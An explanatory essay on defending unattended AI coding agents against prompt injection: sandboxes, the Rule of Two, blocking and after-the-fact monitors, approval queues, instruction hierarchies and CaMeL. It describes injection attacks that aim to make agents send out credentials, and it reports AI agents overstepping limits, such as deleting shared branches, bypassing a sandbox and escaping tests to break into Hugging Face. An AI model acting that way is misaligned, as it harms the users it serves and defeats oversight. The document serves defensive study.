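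The operator can also give each run a new environment and delete it afterwards. Claude.ai does this with its containers, whose files last only for one session. If a bug report tricks the agent into installing hostile software during one run, the next run starts without it. This protection covers only what the operator deletes. The Cline agent worked in a temporary environment, but its job shared a cache with the release job, and that cache remained after the environment was deleted.

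Long-lived project folders have the same problem. Anthropic advises Claude Code users to follow an unattended run with a review of the paths they left writable. On Linux they should also review anything the session created, because Anthropic's standalone sandbox software lists the files to protect at launch and does not cover files that appear later.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An operator who finds all these settings hard to combine can start with a simpler test. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison warned against giving the same agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can use the untrusted content to instruct such an agent to collect the private data and send it to them. This kind of theft fails if the operator fully removes any one of the three.

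The unrestricted nightly agent reads strangers' reports, has access to private data, and can send data out. The maintainers cannot remove the reports without abandoning the task, so they have to take away one of the other two.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from stealing data to changing things. It says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

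- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, Meta wants a person to approve actions or some other reliable check. Nobody can approve actions during an unattended run, so the operator has to use another reliable check, divide the task or choose a different task.

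An agent with only two of the properties can still be unsafe. Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things can do harm without any private data. The Cline agent, for example, exposed almost no secrets directly but could tamper with the shared cache. The rule also depends on how the operator classifies her systems. An operator who looked only at the Cline agent's formal permissions might have concluded that it had no access to anything sensitive.

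The properties can change during a session. Meta's guidance allows an agent to browse the web, then permanently lose its connection before it opens internal files. Strands Box can enforce a similar switch by blocking outgoing web requests once the agent has read from a folder of customer data. Cloud Codex also makes a switch between its two phases, but it removes the secrets and the internet connection before the agent begins.

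### How current products combine the limits

Anthropic uses a different pattern for each of three groups of users. Claude.ai runs code on Anthropic's servers, where the user has nothing to configure. Claude Code runs on a developer's machine and relies partly on the developer's ability to judge a command. Cowork is for people who may not be able to read a command, so it runs code in a virtual machine with a fixed boundary. The table compares these designs with Codex and OpenShell, using defaults from the companies' 2026 documentation.

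| Design | Where commands or code run | What they can reach by default | What stays outside the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Files in that session's container, and none on the user's machine | Connectors to the user's other services |
| Claude Code's command sandbox | The user's machine | Can read most of the disk and write to the working folder; no internet domain until someone allows it | File-editing tools, add-on servers, automatic scripts and control of the screen |
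| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | The folder the user selects, Claude's settings folder and approved internet destinations | The loop that calls the model, local add-on servers and connectors |
| Codex, local | The user's machine | Can read most of the disk and write to most of the project; no network | App connectors, add-on servers, browser control and commands the user approves to run outside |
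| Codex, cloud | Container on OpenAI's servers | The project; no internet and no setup secrets once the agent starts | The setup scripts, which have internet access |
| OpenShell | Container or virtual machine, with a separate supervisor | Can read system folders and write to the working and temporary folders; no network until a policy allows it | The supervisor and any outside services the policy permits |

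The last column matters most for an unattended run. Claude Code's command sandbox covers the agent's shell commands, but its built-in file-editing tool and any add-on servers run directly on the machine. Anthropic therefore says this sandbox is not enough by itself for fully unattended runs, and recommends putting the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or its standalone sandbox software. Anthropic's example container has a firewall that blocks connections to unapproved destinations.

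Cowork originally ran the entire agent inside a virtual machine. Whenever the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working, so Anthropic moved the loop that calls the model outside and left code execution inside. Anthropic considers the security effect minimal because the virtual machine still controls what the code can access. Anthropic also moved local add-on servers outside, partly because some of them need to work with programs on the user's computer. Administrators decide which of those servers to allow, as they would for other software.

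Local Codex has a similar gap after a run ends. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that adds hostile code to a code-formatting tool stored in the project. The sandbox permits the change, and the usual list of edited files may not show it. If the developer's editor runs that tool whenever she saves a file, the hostile code runs outside the sandbox. OpenAI relies on training to make the model less likely to add such code.

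Products also differ in what happens when the sandbox cannot start. By default, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed. GitLab, which hosts code and runs pipelines, wraps its agents in Anthropic's sandbox software and says that if the sandbox fails, the job continues without it and logs a warning. Both products have a setting that stops the job instead. On a Mac, Codex refuses to run a command if it cannot enforce the selected policy. Refusing is the better default for unattended runs, because no one may see a warning until the run is over.

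By default, GitHub's cloud agent, Copilot, runs behind a firewall that allows a recommended list of sites for downloading libraries. If the firewall blocks a request while the agent is preparing a code change, GitHub adds a warning to the proposed change, so the maintainer sees the blocked request when deciding whether to accept the code.

Sandboxes also reduce how often an agent has to ask for permission. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% in its internal use. Its article gives no sample size, and the figure measures interruptions rather than successful attacks. The nightly agent's operator has to settle the remaining requests in advance, preferably by refusing them. Codex, for example, can run in its sandbox without ever asking for approval.

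### The nightly agent without limits and with them

Suppose the maintainers first run the nightly agent under one maintainer's normal account on an office server. The server holds her private keys, several other projects and a token that allows changes to the main version of the code. The agent can contact any address, and it runs until it decides it has finished.

In the rebuilt run, a small program outside the agent's environment downloads the new bug reports and a copy of the code. It puts them in a new virtual machine with no personal files or real credentials. The agent can change the copy of the code and a temporary folder, but not its own settings or the scripts that version control runs automatically.

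The machine can connect only to a proxy, which lets the agent download from one library registry and contact the model provider. The proxy attaches the model key itself, allows only text-generation requests to the provider, and stops when the night's bill reaches $20. Another program shuts the machine down after two hours. If the sandbox or the proxy fails to start, the run does not begin.

When the agent finishes, the outside program collects its changes as text without running them. It rejects changes to the project's pipeline instructions and posts the rest as a proposal, using a token that cannot alter the main version. Automated tests then run the proposed code without credentials, and they do not share a cache with the job that publishes releases.

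The table lists what a compromised agent could do in each case. The spending and time limits are invented, and the right-hand column applies only if every boundary works.

| | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Every file the maintainer's account can open, including keys and other projects | The public code, the bug reports and the libraries it downloads |
| Change | The main version of the code, the maintainer's files and anything her keys can alter | Its own copy of the code and the text of one proposal |
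| Send | Any readable file to any address | Download requests to the registry, text to the model provider and a public proposal |
| Spend | As much as the model account and any stolen cloud accounts allow | At most $20 and two hours per night |
| Leave behind | Hostile software on the server, altered code and stolen keys that still work | The proposal and records kept by the outside services |

An attacker who compromised the contained agent every night for a year could waste up to $7,300 of model use, though the maintainers would probably notice useless proposals long before the year ended. The loss from an unrestricted run has no such maximum, because it depends on what someone does with the stolen keys.

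In this design the contained agent still reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside, so it has two of Meta's three properties. A hostile bug report could make it write offensive text in a public proposal or waste a maintainer's time with a fix that does nothing. If the project keeps unpublished reports of security flaws, the program that prepares the run has to leave them out, or the agent could reveal them in its proposal.

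The most serious remaining danger is a fix with a hidden weakness, which a maintainer might accept and ship in the next release. The proposed code can also do harm before she accepts it if she runs it on her own laptop, where her keys are. She should test it in another sandbox and read the code before she merges it.

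## The case for supervising the run

People who favour supervision start from the harm an agent can do within its permissions. The contained nightly agent, for example, can still propose a fix with a hidden weakness, because writing fixes is its job. A boundary treats every use of a permission the same way, whereas a monitor can assess what a particular action would do and whether the user asked for it.

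### Judging how an agent uses its access

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents went too far, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one of them. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent listed branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. A rule against deleting shared branches would have prevented this, but it would also have stopped the agent from helping a user who did want them gone, and telling those two users apart requires reading the request.

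Supervision may also catch harm that nobody thought to forbid. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed the test's public instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub, and got past a sandbox that should have blocked outside access.

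OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed this kind of behaviour. The company says it found the problems because it had limited and monitored the model's use. It paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It reports that improving the model's results on those tests made the model behave more safely in real use.

OpenAI concluded that a monitor for such runs has to judge the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would approve. Borah (2026), in *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident*, makes the same argument about a more serious case. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal hacking tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Borah points out that installing a package, looking up a credential and sending a request each look ordinary alone.

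A long run can also become riskier as it proceeds. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied too much on an initial judgement of the model's intent (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). He believes that whenever an agent gains a new capability, someone or something should reassess which tools it may use and whether the task should continue.

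Few people could read everything a busy agent does. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos* quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who suggests having many language models read the logs constantly for signs of a threat, though he adds that AI systems can still be quite unreliable.

These people propose supervision alongside containment. Borah, for example, also wants strict limits on credentials and network access, and he thinks controls that depend on predicting a model's behaviour are a mistake. All of them argue that limits leave some harms uncovered, and that someone has to watch for those.

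### Approval by a person

In the oldest form of supervision, the program around the model holds each tool call until a person accepts or refuses it. The person may know things that aren't in any log, such as that a colleague is still using an old branch. But Claude Code's users accept 93% of these requests, so the person may also stop reading them.

Nobody is present during an unattended run to approve the agent's calls. According to Anthropic's documentation, if an operator starts Claude Code with its non-interactive command and sets no permission mode, recent versions block every call that needs approval unless a rule or script the operator has written approves it. This default is safe, but it may leave the nightly agent unable to run the project's code and reproduce the bug.

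### Approval by a classifier

Claude Code's auto mode replaces the person with a classifier, here a language model that decides whether to allow an action before it happens. Most actions don't need its approval. The agent can read and search files, edit files inside the project and run commands on the user's own list of permitted commands. However, auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any shell command, because they would let the most dangerous actions skip the classifier. The classifier judges the rest, including other shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

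The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and clears many harmless actions that the quick check would have stopped. The default rules forbid more than twenty kinds of action, such as destroying data, sending internal data outside, switching off logs and running code from unfamiliar sources. By default the classifier trusts only the project the agent is working on, but the operator can add her company's servers.

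It also checks whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic tells it to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised, even if that choice would help with the task. For example, a request to "cancel my job" doesn't authorise the agent to cancel the job with the most similar name, which may belong to someone else.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's comments so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and removes tool results because hostile text usually arrives in them. If the nightly agent used auto mode, the classifier would not receive the stranger's bug report. It would receive the maintainers' request to reproduce and fix bugs, followed by a command that sends credentials to an unknown address, and it could refuse that command without knowing what had prompted it.

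The drawback is that the classifier cannot check where a detail came from. Suppose a genuine bug report says that the crash happens only with a sample file on the reporter's website. The classifier cannot see the report, so it might well refuse the request to download the file. It also relies on the user's messages being trustworthy, and in Anthropic's phishing exercise they were not.

When the classifier refuses an action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer approach rather than try to get around the block. A mistaken refusal usually means the agent needs one more attempt. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks a person, or ends the process if there is no one to ask. A stranger could therefore stop the nightly agent from finishing its work by filing a bug report that provokes enough refusals, but that is much less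 harmful than a stolen token.

Agents that delegate work need an extra check. When one agent gives a task to another, the instruction looks like a user message to the second agent's classifier, so everything in it seems authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the first agent hands it over, and can refuse it. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews what that agent did, but by then it can only attach a warning to the results.

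### A program that reads the record

An after-the-fact monitor lets actions go ahead and then checks the record of them. The one OpenAI built for its long-running model checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the agent is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. For an unattended run, the pause is more useful than the alert because the agent can stay paused until the user returns.

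OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, though OpenAI gives no catch rate. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity, but one of them was a command to end every process the agent could on its machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

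Some monitors also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. This text may reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. OpenAI already used such monitors on much of its other work, but not on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI claims that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after the incident, when it already knew what to look for. The alert that exposed the activity came on 19 July, days after the breach.

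A record is useful only if it is complete and the agent cannot change it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise running agents where they cannot write to the logs and comparing the agents' reports with what the system recorded. They also warn that tools may act outside what a monitor covers, and that logs can be so long and repetitive that useful signs are hard to find.

Someone also has to act on what the record shows. An OpenAI team noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the people who led the response to a July outage did not know how extensive that activity was.

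### Keeping the decisive steps for people

Many security officials accept that programs can check routine actions but want people to approve the few that matter most. In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and partners including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) say an agent should get a person's approval before taking a high-impact action or one where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records.

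The guidance also says that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, a compromised agent could decide that none of its actions needed it. The agencies recommend sorting actions by likely impact and by how easy they are to undo. For moderate risks they suggest approval by several agents, and for high risks they want a person's approval as well. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its call for human approval of high-impact actions in July.

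One recommendation is to hold any request to delete logs until a person reviews it. This would stop the agencies' hypothetical insider, who used an update agent to delete firewall logs.

The agencies also list outgoing network connections among the actions that may need approval. The nightly agent makes many such connections to download libraries, and a maintainer could not approve each one at three in the morning. She can approve the library registry in advance by putting it on the allowlist, and refuse or postpone all other connections.

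The operator can postpone an action by giving the agent a tool that queues a request for the action instead of performing it. Suppose the nightly agent decides it should delete an obsolete branch. The tool records the exact branch and the proposed command outside the sandbox, and the agent continues with another bug. In the morning, a maintainer approves or rejects the request. A separate program holds the credential for deleting branches and acts only on approved requests.

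The maintainer should see the command as well as the agent's explanation of it, because the explanation may be misleading. Her approval should apply only to the branch as it was when the agent made the request. If a colleague has added work since then, the program should request approval again.

Some tasks cannot continue until a person makes a decision. *Auto Mode*, an independent guide to Claude Code, describes a setting that pauses an unattended session at a tool call, so the operator can resume it later and have her script check the call again. This keeps the agent's place in the task, but an agent that pauses ten minutes into the night will do nothing until morning. Queues therefore suit actions at the end of a task better than actions in the middle. The nightly agent's usual output already works this way, since its fix does not affect the main code until a maintainer accepts it.

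### Containment and monitoring compared

| | Containment | Blocking monitor | After-the-fact monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the decision | Before the run | Before each checked action | After the action |
| Must it recognise harm? | No, but the operator must choose suitable limits | Yes | Yes |
| How it fails | A limit is missing, too loose or breakable | It approves a harmful action, or the action never reaches it | It misses the harm or notices too late |
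| What it leaves to inspect | The rules, and any log of refused requests | The checked requests and the decisions on them | A record of the run, including steps that looked harmless |

### When an alarm comes too late

An after-the-fact monitor can prevent a harm only if it works faster than the harm does:

detection time + response time < time to harm

Detection time starts with the first sign that the monitor could recognise and ends with the alarm. Response time lasts from the alarm until a person or program stops the run. Time to harm starts at the same first sign and ends when the damage is done. If detection time and response time add up to more than the time to harm, the run stops too late.

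OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident gives realistic response times. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. A team that used all the time allowed would therefore stop the run an hour after the flag. That is fast enough for an attack that takes a day to develop, and OpenAI's claimed warning time of more than a day would have been ample. OpenAI is also building tools to end an evaluation automatically if staff don't respond.

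If a stranger wants the unrestricted nightly agent's token, the agent can send it out in one request. Suppose the request takes half a second, and a monitor reads the log every ten seconds and shuts down the machine instantly when it finds a problem. These figures are invented and favour the monitor, but the token would still usually be gone before the monitor detected the request. The agent might search for credentials first, which would give an earlier sign, but that search may finish only a second or two before the request.

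The alarm can still prevent later harm, because a stolen token does no damage until someone uses it. In the Cline case, about two weeks passed between the apparent tampering with the cache and the unauthorised release. If the token leaked through that cache, an alarm in those two weeks could have led the maintainers to replace it, provided they identified the right token.

Some harm builds up gradually, so a late alarm can still limit it. If an agent is deleting records from a database of a million at 100 a minute, and the operator takes ten minutes to notice and stop it, she loses about 1,000 records. A monitor that stops the run within one minute reduces the loss to at most 100.

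A blocking monitor avoids this race because the action waits for the monitor's decision. If the classifier takes ten seconds to assess a request, the token stays where it is during that time. A maintainer who reviews the queue at nine in the morning also prevents the harm, but delays the work by several hours.

### What a blocking monitor misses

A blocking monitor can still approve the wrong action. Auto mode let through 17% of a small set of real actions in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to the agent overwriting the project's history.

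Other harmful actions never reach the monitor. Auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project, because the user can review them later in the version history. If a bug report leads the nightly agent to write a hidden weakness into its fix, the classifier may never check that edit. This exception is reasonable if a maintainer reads the code carefully, but it relies on her to catch the most serious danger that remains in the contained run.

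Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes systems. It does consider auto mode better than letting the agent act without any checks, which many users would otherwise do. The comparison with no checks is often more relevant for an unattended run with no one available to review actions.

### Supervision inside a contained run

In the combined view, a boundary should allow or block most actions and a monitor should judge the rest. OpenAI uses this arrangement in Codex, where a separate agent, rather than the user, reviews requests to act outside the sandbox.

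*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. A sandbox can therefore leave a monitor few decisions to make, though these figures don't show how many of the approved actions were safe.

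Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the Codex reviewer can read tool results and the agent's visible comments, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains. This lets it check whether a web address came from the bug report, but hostile text in that report may also reach the reviewer. In some cases, OpenAI's testers could mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never checks its actions.

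OpenAI advises users who get too many routine approval requests to adjust the sandbox first, for example by adding one scratch folder the agent needs. If they instead taught the reviewer to approve such requests, it would have to make the same decision repeatedly and could err each time.

Firm rules can also limit what a classifier can approve. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, Claude Code applies rules that forbid an action or require a person's approval for it before the auto mode classifier. An operator can therefore forbid all changes to the main version of the code and let the classifier judge other commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends using the mode in isolated environments, because the classifier may allow some risky actions.

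Containment can also give an after-the-fact monitor more time. If the operator limits the agent to deleting ten records a minute, the agent deletes 100 records during the ten-minute delay in the earlier example, instead of 1,000. If she keeps the real token outside the sandbox, the agent can't leak it in a single request before the monitor reacts. But isolation can also make monitoring harder, because security software on the host computer may not be able to detect activity inside the agent's virtual machine. The operator then has to collect logs from the proxy or from inside the virtual machine.

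After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adopted the principle that it should never assume any single control is fully robust, and that its controls should be independent of one another. Two monitors built on the same model may not be independent, because one misleading text could fool both.

The rebuilt nightly run would keep its existing limits. A classifier would check the shell commands, and a program outside the virtual machine would read the proxy's log and shut the machine down if it found something suspicious. Requests to delete branches would wait in the queue. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that agents stop and refer uncertain situations to a person, so if the classifier fails during the night, the outside program should end the run and leave a note for the maintainers.

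## The case for making the agent hard to compromise

Containment and supervision both assume that a stranger's text may take over the agent. People who favour prevention would rather stop the takeover, because limiting what an agent can reach doesn't protect the work it does within that limit. If a stranger's text took over the rebuilt nightly agent, for example, the agent could still write a fix with a hidden weakness, whereas an agent that ignored the stranger's instructions would just fix the bug.

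Prevention also lets the agent keep its access. An agent that answers a user's email has to read strangers' messages, read private ones and send replies, a combination known as the lethal trifecta. The user can contain that agent only by taking away part of its job. If the agent reliably ignored instructions in the messages, the user could leave its permissions alone.

A better-trained model also protects people who never configure anything, because every operator gets it with the next release. A sandbox protects only those who set it up correctly, and Cline's maintainers missed the shared cache even though they had restricted their agent's permissions. OpenAI says that most known attacks on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. This suggests that training already prevents a good deal of harm, although the company is judging its own product.

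The case for making the agent hard to compromise depends on how reliable the prevention is, because an attacker can keep trying. Training and filters make a takeover less likely. Some newer designs go further and try to prevent untrusted text from controlling the agent's actions, even if it completely misleads a model.

### Ranking instructions by source

Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared language models to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges. They proposed training models to defer to the more privileged source when two instructions conflict, with the developer's instructions ranked above the user's and both ranked above text from tools. They trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts of this kind.

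Later work has added levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five, and penalises a model more heavily during training for violations near the top, since letting a web page override a platform's safety rules is worse than letting it override a user's choice of format.

A ranking helps only when the model recognises a conflict. An order to email the maintainers' credentials to a stranger plainly conflicts with their wishes, but the model may miss the conflict when a harmful step is worded as part of reproducing the bug.

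The model has also only learned a tendency to follow the ranking, which attacks can overcome. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of GPT-4o-mini, an older model with this kind of training. Existing attacks succeeded about 68% of the time on one benchmark and 75% on another, even though nobody had tailored them to the model.

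### Training against automated attackers

Developers can also train a model on attacks. A program, often another language model, writes injections and learns from the ones that work. The developers then train the target model to carry on with the user's task when it encounters them. They repeat the cycle, and the target model becomes harder to attack each time. The program can try far more wordings than a human team, and the developers may find a weakness before outsiders do.

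How well a defence scores depends heavily on the attacker used to test it. StruQ and SecAlign train models on examples of injections, and both had attack success rates near zero in their developers' tests. Other researchers then attacked the trained models with a search program that adjusted its text to defeat them. According to Narisetty and colleagues, StruQ failed in 80% to 100% of attempts and SecAlign in 46% to 88%, depending on the benchmark. Nasr and colleagues separately tested twelve published defences with attacks designed around each one, and most failed more than 90% of the time.

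These results support training against an attacker that adapts. They also show why a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of what a determined person could do.

### Screening what the agent reads

A screen checks each tool result before the model reads it. DataFilter, for example, is a separate model that takes the user's request and the untrusted text and removes hostile instructions while keeping what the task needs.

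*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) combines two steps. One extracts the data the agent needs from a tool result, and the other checks whether the raw text would trigger a tool call. An operator can run them in either order.

Screening is fairly easy to add to an existing agent. A screen that *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested on GPT-4o roughly halved the text the agent read, though the models wrote 2.67 times as much as they did with no defence.

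However, the screen is usually a language model too, so hostile text can fool it. It also cannot remove every instruction from a bug report, because the nightly agent needs some of them to reproduce the crash.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed using two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and the designer expects it may "go rogue at any moment".

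A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between the privileged and quarantined models. If the user asks for a summary of her latest email, the controller fetches the email and stores it under a name such as $VAR1. The quarantined model summarises it, and the controller stores the summary as $VAR2. The privileged model then instructs the controller to show $VAR2 to the user, without receiving its contents. The controller may pass an answer from the quarantined model to the privileged one only if it can verify the answer, for example by checking that it is one of a few permitted categories.

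Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model ruins the protection.

In a related pattern, plan-then-execute, the agent commits to its steps before it reads anything untrusted. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommends a paper by eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that includes this pattern and several others. The patterns stop an agent from solving arbitrary tasks, in return for more security.

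A fixed plan can still go wrong. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document that Bob requested, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The plan is to open the notes, extract the address, fetch the document and send it. An attacker who can edit the notes replaces Bob's address with their own. The assistant carries out every step as planned and sends the document to the attacker.

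### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, closes this gap by also tracking data. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program line by line and calls the tools.

The interpreter attaches tags to every value. The tags record where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). A value derived from another inherits its tags, so an address that the quarantined model extracts from the notes remains untrusted.

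Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the inputs against the operator's rules. For example, a rule might let the assistant send email only to trusted addresses. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, points out that the system can ask the user about an unfamiliar address. The system can therefore stop the document from reaching the attacker without deciding whether the notes contain an attack.

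### The nightly agent under CaMeL

Suppose the maintainers rebuild the nightly agent this way. The privileged model sees only their standing request and a description of the tools. Before it reads any report, it writes a plan, which might look like this in simplified form:

```
for report in fetch_new_reports():
    test = quarantined_model("Write a test that reproduces this bug", report)
    outcome = run_test(test)
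    fix = quarantined_model("Write a fix", report, outcome, project_code)
    post_proposal(fix)
```

The interpreter fetches the stranger's report and tags it as public text. The quarantined model reads it, including the instruction to gather credentials and send them to an outside address. Even if this fools the model completely, the model has no tools, so it can only return a bad answer, which the interpreter stores as `test` with the same tag. No step in the plan opens the maintainers' credential files or contacts the stranger's address, and nothing in the report can add such a step.

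The rules matter when something from the report enters a later tool call. Suppose the plan also had a step to download a sample file from the reporter's website, so that the stranger chose the address. A rule could restrict downloads to sites that the maintainers have named. With nobody awake to approve an exception, the interpreter would refuse the download, and the agent would have to skip that bug.

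Running the test is riskier because a misled model wrote the code. The interpreter detects the plan's call to `run_test` but not what the code does once it starts, so the maintainers still need to run it in a sandbox with no credentials and no open internet connection.

The agent's plan also must not hand control to instructions in the data it reads. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes this problem in a test of CaMeL without its rules, where the task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop that could call whichever tool the file named, which gave control back to the file's author. Two attacks succeeded that the two-model split would normally have stopped.

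The fix also carries the public tag. A rule can allow text tagged public in a proposal, which a maintainer will read, and keep it out of the main code. But the quarantined model wrote the fix after reading the hostile report, so a weakness hidden in the fix would pass every check.

The design suits an email assistant better than a bug fixer. In the email task, the quarantined model only has to find an address, and the important decision is where to send the document. In the nightly run, the quarantined model does nearly all the difficult work. A programmer also tends to look at one result before deciding what to try next, but a plan written in advance allows that only where the planner foresaw the possible results.

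### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel systems, with 629 test cases in which the agent meets an injection. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported in 2025 that an agent using OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of the tasks with the CaMeL defence and 84% without it. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded.

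Garby and colleagues examined the two injections that the benchmark recorded as successful. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a document that the attacker had changed. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted the quoted text as a successful attack.

When other researchers later tested CaMeL, it was as secure as first reported but completed far fewer tasks. Two of these tests are in *AgentSys* (2026), which used the small model GPT-4o-mini, and *SecureClaw* (2026).

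| Test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's developers (2025) | None within its threat model | 77% |
| *AgentSys* | None | 30% |
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks only | None in the runs that finished | 18 of 48 runs (38%) with each of two models |

All three later tests come from the developers of competing systems, who had less reason to get the best results from CaMeL. The choice of model also matters, because the privileged model has to write a correct program without seeing the data. *MetaPermit* (2026), which presents another rival system, examined 5,581 cases where CaMeL stopped the attack but did not finish the user's task. In 4,706 of them, the model made at most two tool calls before stopping.

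The rules also block legitimate work. In the banking tests, switching them on roughly halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan for that task, so the fixed plan alone generally defeats it. In the other 47, the attack could succeed through steps already in the plan, so stopping it depends on the rules.

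CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks where one agent delegates to others. Putting every agent under CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They left the data rules off, and turning them on would probably have reduced completion further.

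On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of that improvement came from two older models, because GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. A fixed set of attacks therefore cannot show much benefit from CaMeL on the newest models. The stronger argument for CaMeL is that an attacker cannot add a step to the agent's plan by wording the attack better.

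There is little evidence on how well these designs work against attackers who adapt to them. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes for the task. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote to mislead the rule-writing model succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But they used one hand-written attack and a small model, and they work for LaunchSafe, which builds its own tools on the same principle. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

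### Newer designs and their adoption

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that is the successor closest to the nightly agent. Before the agent opens any file, a separate model call predicts which files and commands the task will need, using only the user's request and the names of the project's files. Ordinary software checks that prediction and sets it as a fixed limit on what the agent may do.

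Each agent then gets only part of that access. For example, the agent that runs the tests cannot edit the source code, so an instruction hidden in the test output cannot make it replace a security key. A single policy for the whole task would allow that edit, because another agent needs to change source files to fix the bug.

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five Python repair tasks, with injections in five places, such as code comments and test output. The agent carried out the attacker's action in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under the looser policies. It completed 68 repairs with CapScope and 68 to 72 under the other policies. CapScope reduces task completion much less than CaMeL does because it lets the agent read the project and revise its plan as it works. Its guarantee is also weaker, since an injected instruction can still make the agent misuse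 any permission it has.

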